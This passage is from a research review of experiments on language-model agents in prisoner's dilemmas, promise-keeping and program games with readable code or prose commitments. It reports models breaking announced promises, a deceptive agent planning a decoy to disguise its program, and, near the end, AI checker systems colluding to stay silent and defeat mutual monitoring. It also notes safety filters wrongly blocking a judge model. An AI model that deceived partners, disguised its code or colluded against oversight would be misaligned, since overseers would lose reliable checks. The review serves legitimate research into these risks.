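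The prompt gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality. Before choosing, the agents exchanged messages in English, exchanged ten numbers with no agreed meaning, saw random numbers from a computer, or exchanged nothing. Each pair was two copies of the same model and played 50 separate games in each condition.

Two selfish agents cooperated at these rates in the one-shot game:

| Model | With English messages | Comparison |
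|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0% with no messages |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 74% on average in all other conditions |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 53% when the agents exchanged decimal numbers |

GPT-4o cooperated a little more with English messages than in the comparison conditions, while the other two models cooperated much less. Mistral's selfish agents almost never cooperated in any condition.

These low rates don't necessarily mean that the models broke promises. The prompt told them to stay in character and "be convincing", so a selfish agent could announce that it would defect. In one sample exchange, a cooperative GPT-4o agent proposed mutual cooperation, and its selfish partner answered that both should defect. Each then played the move it had proposed. A contract requires both players to accept the same terms, a step this experiment lacks.

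Irrelevant text also affected cooperation here. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59 per cent of the time after seeing random numbers, compared with an average of 95 per cent in the other conditions. A contract compared only with irrelevant text might therefore seem to help just because that text lowered cooperation, so an experiment also needs a condition with no added text.

Buscemi and colleagues also ran ten-round games in which they told the agents that only the final round's penalty would count, so defecting was still dominant in that round. Selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated in the final round 18 per cent of the time with English messages and 96 per cent with numbers. But when a selfish GPT-4o agent played a cooperative one, final-round cooperation was 53 per cent with English and 19 per cent with numbers. The effect of talking depends so much on the model that a result from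 one model does not reliably predict the result from another.

### When models break promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied promise-breaking directly in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, six one-shot games for groups of three to five. They told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its action in private. The prompt's stated goal was to maximise the model's own payout.

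On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements and tested every possible combination, so many of the promises were ones that no sensible player would make. A model assigned a promise to contribute nothing to a public pool counted as breaking it if it contributed something, so the figure is not the rate at which models break promises to cooperate.

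The models broke their promises 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so could benefit the model without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it could benefit the model at the group's expense. The lower figure is more relevant to a partner in a cooperative contract.

Two of the experiment's games have the same structure as the two-player prisoner's dilemma, but for larger groups. The experiment doesn't include the two-player version itself. One of the two is a public goods game. In the other, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, though all would be better off if everybody ordered the cheap one. Selfish promise-breaking was concentrated in these two games, where a player can profit from breaking a promise only by hurting the group.

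A judge model, GPT-5.1, assessed the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of this reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, so some models may have ignored the announcement rather than decided to betray anyone. The commitment part of Schiavone's template could help a model that would otherwise overlook its pledge, but it gives a model that has already weighed the pledge against its payoff no new reason to cooperate.

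Huang and colleagues' results give little reason to expect models with a selfish goal to take their own promises more seriously than assigned ones. Most models told to maximise their own payoff broke the unenforced agreements they had voted for, whereas models with no instruction about whose payoff to maximise did very well. The goal in the prompt thus mattered far more than the models' authorship of the agreement.

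### Talk works better when interests align

In a stag hunt, players have no reason to lie about their plans if they expect others to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four different models play this game. When each agent could send one word before choosing, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. Agents can therefore coordinate without a contract that has definitions, remedies or signatures.

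They also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another:

| Growth of the common pot | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 times | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 times | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 times | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the smaller growth rate, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs by almost a third, so measuring only contributions would have made the messages look helpful. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the loss to the exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled that they intended to cooperate. Exploitation only moves points between players, while punishment destroys them, so most of the loss presumably came from punishment.

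With the larger growth rate, the conflict of interest almost disappears. Four players share a pot that grows fourfold, so a player who contributes a point gets it back, and each of the others gains a point too. The perfect cooperation in this condition is therefore further evidence that models can coordinate, but little evidence of whether they would keep a promise that lowered their own payoff.

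### Promises between people

People often keep promises that nobody can enforce. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) attributed this to people's wish to avoid the guilt of letting others down. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) found that discussion reduces defection in group dilemmas largely because people commit to cooperating and then do so.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) compared communication with a person and with a language model. Its 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without messages, participants cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds. Cooperation was 84 per cent when they could talk freely before the first round, and only slightly higher, at 85 per cent, when they could talk before every round.

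Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time when their partner defected. If models resemble people in this respect, a clause that promises retaliation will be less reliable than a pledge to cooperate.

However, the game gave people a selfish reason to keep their word, because breaking it could reduce their future earnings. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37. There was an 80 per cent chance of another round. Against a partner who defects forever once the other player defects (grim trigger), cooperation is worthwhile when that chance is at least (37 − 30) ÷ (37 − 17), or 35 per cent.

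The experiment also provides little evidence about whether GPT-5.2 keeps promises to cooperate when it would otherwise defect. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games in every condition, including the one without messages, and it rarely defected first, so conversation could change almost nothing about its behavior.

The models that broke their agreements most consistently had been told to be selfish, whereas people in these experiments choose their own goals, so the results don't show that people keep promises and models don't. A fairer comparison is with Huang and colleagues' models that had no such instructions. Those models, like Anwar and Georgalos's participants, did much better after talking, though perhaps for different reasons. A person may feel guilty about breaking a promise, while a model may just be completing a conversation in which it has already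 said what it will do.

### Changing only the form of the contract

No experiment appears to have changed only the form of a contract within a matrix game. Huang and colleagues compared text with code, but only the code was enforced. The worded and coded contracts in CT-Bench also differ in more than form, and CT-Bench isn't a matrix game. Buscemi and colleagues varied the form of messages in a matrix game, but the English messages could state a plan, while the numeric messages had no agreed meaning.

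A student abstract, *Schema-Induced Games for Naming*, compares forms of communication more closely, though it doesn't involve contracts or a matrix game. Its agents had to agree on a name, communicating either in free text or in a fixed format. The fixed format produced up to 5.8 times as much agreement. But agents in a naming game have no reason to go back on what they agreed, so the result is relevant to how a contract helps agents coordinate, but not to its power to bind them.

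Researchers could test directly, and at little expense, whether the form of a contract affects cooperation. They could write one agreement, such as "both players choose A0", as free text, as a filled-in template, as structured data and as code. They would put one version in each model's prompt, tell the model that nobody will enforce it, and have it play a single round. The terms and payoffs would be identical, so a consistent difference in cooperation would have to come from how the models respond to the form.

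The result of testing an unenforced contract would depend on how often the chosen models cooperate without one. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 490 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic stories, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Without any intervention, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. A test on Claude could therefore show almost no increase in cooperation, even if the contract worked.

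## Experiments with programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that acts for them and can read the other program's source code before acting. Such a program can serve as a contract because it fixes in advance what the player will do in each case, the other side can inspect it, and the player can't change it once it is running. Each player commits alone, whereas a payment contract takes effect only when everyone signs.

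In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a **program equilibrium** as a pair of programs where neither player can get a higher payoff by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of actions.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's source code equals its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to 1984.

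Suppose Player 1 submits CliqueBot in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Player 2's payoff then depends on which program they submit:

| Player 2 submits | CliqueBot's action | Player 2's action | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| "Always defect" | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| CliqueBot with one variable renamed | Defect | Defect | 1 |

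Player 2 could get 3 points only by defecting while CliqueBot cooperates. But CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which would cooperate too. Player 2 therefore can't get more than 2 points, and the same reasoning applies to Player 1. Switching to defection pays off in the ordinary game because the other player's action stays the same, but here it makes CliqueBot defect too. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing only their own program.

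The weakness of this design, shown in the last row of the table, is that renaming a variable turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection, even though it doesn't change what the program does. If two people wrote CliqueBot separately, their programs would almost certainly differ in a name, a space or a comment. To cooperate, the two people would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is a form of joint acceptance.

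### Programs that tolerate different code

One remedy is to test what the other program does instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

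Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove P. If proof length is limited, the argument still works when the limit is high enough.

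A program can also simulate its opponent. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without simulating, with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, and all the earlier ones then copy that choice. With ε at 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average.

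A defector can exploit this program when it cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε. "Always defect" gets 3 points in that case and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. That is less than the 2 points from cooperating if ε is below 0.5. The method is harder to extend to three players, because each simulation may have to start two more. With ε at 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so their number can grow without limit.

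*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other. Players therefore need compatible programs, but not identical ones. Each player's commitment can also depend on the other's, whereas the unilateral payment offers in Jackson and Wilkie's model depend only on actions.

These designs have been hard to use in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of code, which would replace formal proof with a model's judgement.

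### Language models as programmers

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can play program games. In its main experiment, pairs of agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with no one-shot version. Players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 0.

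Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At every stage, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, and the two programs then played ten rounds. Before writing, an agent could study the program its opponent had used in the previous stage. During play, each program received the opponent's current code and the history of the rounds so far.

The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

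Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions, and GPT-4o classified the programs they wrote:

| Instruction | Typical programs |
|---|---|
| Maximise your score | A mixture of defences and attempts to exploit the opponent |
| Maximise your score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent | Mostly defences, with some copying of the opponent's logic |
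| Maximise your score, misleading the opponent where it helps | The most attempts at exploitation, and the only frequent use of feints |

The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two types, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. Agents of every type generally scored highest when paired with a cooperative one. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report payoffs for these pairings but not cooperation rates.

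It is also unclear how much the programs' ability to read each other contributed, because the experiment had no control group whose programs couldn't do so. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents dropped the code-reading parts and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond only to past actions. CoopEval's results show that repetition can support this kind of cooperation without access to code.

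Agents instead used code between stages, as one deceptive agent did in the Coin Game. It studied its opponent's previous program, found a predictable rule for chasing coins, and wrote a program that anticipated the opponent's next step. It planned to add a decoy function to make the program look simpler than it was, but the final program left the decoy out. That program kept an uninformative function name and never read the opponent's current code.

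Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to see which types of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Letting agents read each other's code therefore doesn't by itself select for cooperative agents.

#### A looser version of CliqueBot

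In a separate test, two agents built on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Over ten runs of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, 85.5 per cent of their moves were cooperative. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These figures would fit eight runs of cooperation throughout and two in which the agents mostly failed to cooperate.

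This is encouraging because the agents had not agreed on any text. However, the prompt also advised them to consider cooperating at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback when comparing code was inconclusive. Two programs that skipped the comparison and played tit-for-tat would have cooperated in every round.

#### How well models read code

A commitment in code influences another player only if that player, or their program, can tell what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether twelve models could do this, using 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

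The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original code and 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in it with random strings. It therefore wasn't relying mainly on names such as "Tit for Tat". On the renamed programs, Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 41.5 to 73.9 per cent when it could reason step by step. On average, the models were less accurate on programs with random elements.

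Whether this accuracy is high enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose a reader cooperates with programs it judges to be cooperative. It recognises a cooperative program with probability *q* and mistakes a defecting one for cooperative with probability *r*. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a player who submits a cooperative program gets 2*q* points on average, and one who submits a defecting program gets 1 + 2*r*. Cooperating pays when:

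2(*q* − *r*) > 1

A reader who is right 84 per cent of the time about both kinds of program meets this condition, since 2 × 0.68 is 1.36, but one who is right 70 per cent of the time does not, since 2 × 0.4 is 0.8. The same condition applies to an unreliable judge enforcing a 2-point penalty. Misreading code can therefore undermine cooperation just as misreading prose can, even if the computer executes the code perfectly. The programs in the benchmark were relatively easy to predict, because they responded to an opponent's actions and not to its code.

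### Strategies written in words

Glass replaced the code with short documents in ordinary English, which serve as the strategies in the open-strategy dictator game. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other player or takes them all. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. The judge doesn't write the strategies or play for points.

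Glass converts amounts into points with a logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Every pair plays twice, with the roles reversed, which gives these totals:

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **Player 1 takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

This game is a mild prisoner's dilemma. A player who shares loses 0.68 points and the other player gains 3.43, about five times as much. In CoopEval's version, the other player gains only twice what the cooperating player loses.

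Glass entered nine documents in a tournament in which each also played itself. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other document would lead its owner to share with Mirror, won with 59.1 points. "I always SHARE" came eighth with 48.1. "I always TAKE" came last with 40.4, because only "I always SHARE" shared with it. The ranking depends on the documents Glass chose, and everybody always taking would still be an equilibrium.

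Two Mirror documents depend on each other in a circle, as two copies of DupocBot do. Both sharing and both taking would be consistent. A literal simulation would run forever, but the judge model decided that both should share. A sample answer described Mirror as similar to tit-for-tat and "cooperative in nature". According to Glass, this reading reflects what whoever writes such a document would want, which is plausible. Still, the wording alone doesn't determine the outcome, and a judge model with different tendencies could have decided that both should take.

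Other judge models mostly agreed with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 of the 81 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether a document counted as supporting exploiters. Safety filters wrongly blocked Claude Fable 5 in eight rounds, and an older model had to take its place. Anyone who relied on a judge model to enforce a contract would need a rule for such refusals.

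Even accurate readings did not always produce cooperation. One document, Cooperation coalition, shares only with cooperators who don't support exploiters, so it takes from players who share with everyone. Another, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. The two therefore take from each other, although each shares with Mirror and with copies of itself. To cooperate, their authors would have to negotiate new terms, which a program game doesn't provide for.

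The tournament shows that a conditional commitment written in prose can work if a capable model applies it. It doesn't show whether prose works better or worse than code, because Glass did not test the same strategies in both forms. Glass also suggests that reasoning models defect in one-shot games partly because they can't read the other player's strategy. Testing this explanation would require models that choose their own strategies and have points at stake.

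### How much the other side needs to see

Code determines how a computer will carry out a commitment, but even a short program can be hard to understand. CupodBot, the counterpart of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Both programs take only a few lines to write, but how they would play against each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved, for their proof system, that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A contract stored as structured data, such as CoopEval's one number per action, is far easier to check.

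Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that they defined by hand, without language models as players. They proved the results of matches between eight programs instead of running the matches, because a full search for proofs would take too long. They then calculated the equilibria, some of which led to full cooperation, one to partial cooperation and others to mutual defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DupocBot with probability at least one in nine.

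The results of the replicator-dynamics simulations depend on an unresolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under one assumed answer, every population ended in full cooperation, and under the opposite answer, 95.9 per cent did.

They next varied how much information each program received about its opponent. Their measure of transparency runs from 0, when a program receives no information about which opponent it faces, to 1, when it is told exactly which one. Each program cooperates if its confidence that the opponent is one it would cooperate with is high enough. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 or lower for programs that required only 50 per cent confidence, and 1 for those that required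 certainty.

These thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, so they don't carry over to real agents. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. If each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, then the outcomes of pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

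If an agent publishes a prompt or a statement of strategy but can depart from it without anyone noticing, the text is cheap talk, however clear it is. The experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and by Glass avoid this problem because the experimenter runs exactly the program or document that the other side sees. Outside an experiment, somebody would have to guarantee that the agent follows the text it published, so a readable commitment still needs enforcement.

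### Collusion through readable commitments

Cooperation between two agents can harm a third party. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems that people use to check each other, for example by debating or by reporting misconduct. If each system gains by reporting the other but both would prefer that neither did, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation then means that both stay silent, which defeats the purpose of the checks. Anything that makes conditional commitments easier to read also makes this collusion easier to sustain.

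Their answer is to control what such agents can learn about each other. In their model, full cooperation disappears below a transparency threshold, which can be very low. With programs that required 50 per cent confidence and signals based on how similar their code was, collusion became possible at a transparency of 0.07, so hiding most of the information would not have prevented it. The same restriction would also block useful agreements between agents with different owners.

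Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner emphasise that openness also helps outsiders, since regulators and security teams can inspect the code. They did not test whether inspectors would spot a harmful agreement, and they leave collusion by two agents against a third to future work. Their deceptive agent planned to disguise its program, so an inspector couldn't assume that code written for others to read shows its real purpose.

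Glass bans secret handshakes, in which a document favours others that contain a particular phrase, regardless of how those others behave. This rules out one way of forming a clique, but two agents could still collude through ordinary reciprocity, because each would be responding to the other's real behaviour. A rule against collusion would have to depend on whom the agreed actions harm, and neither the tournament nor the prisoner's dilemma includes a third party whose losses count.
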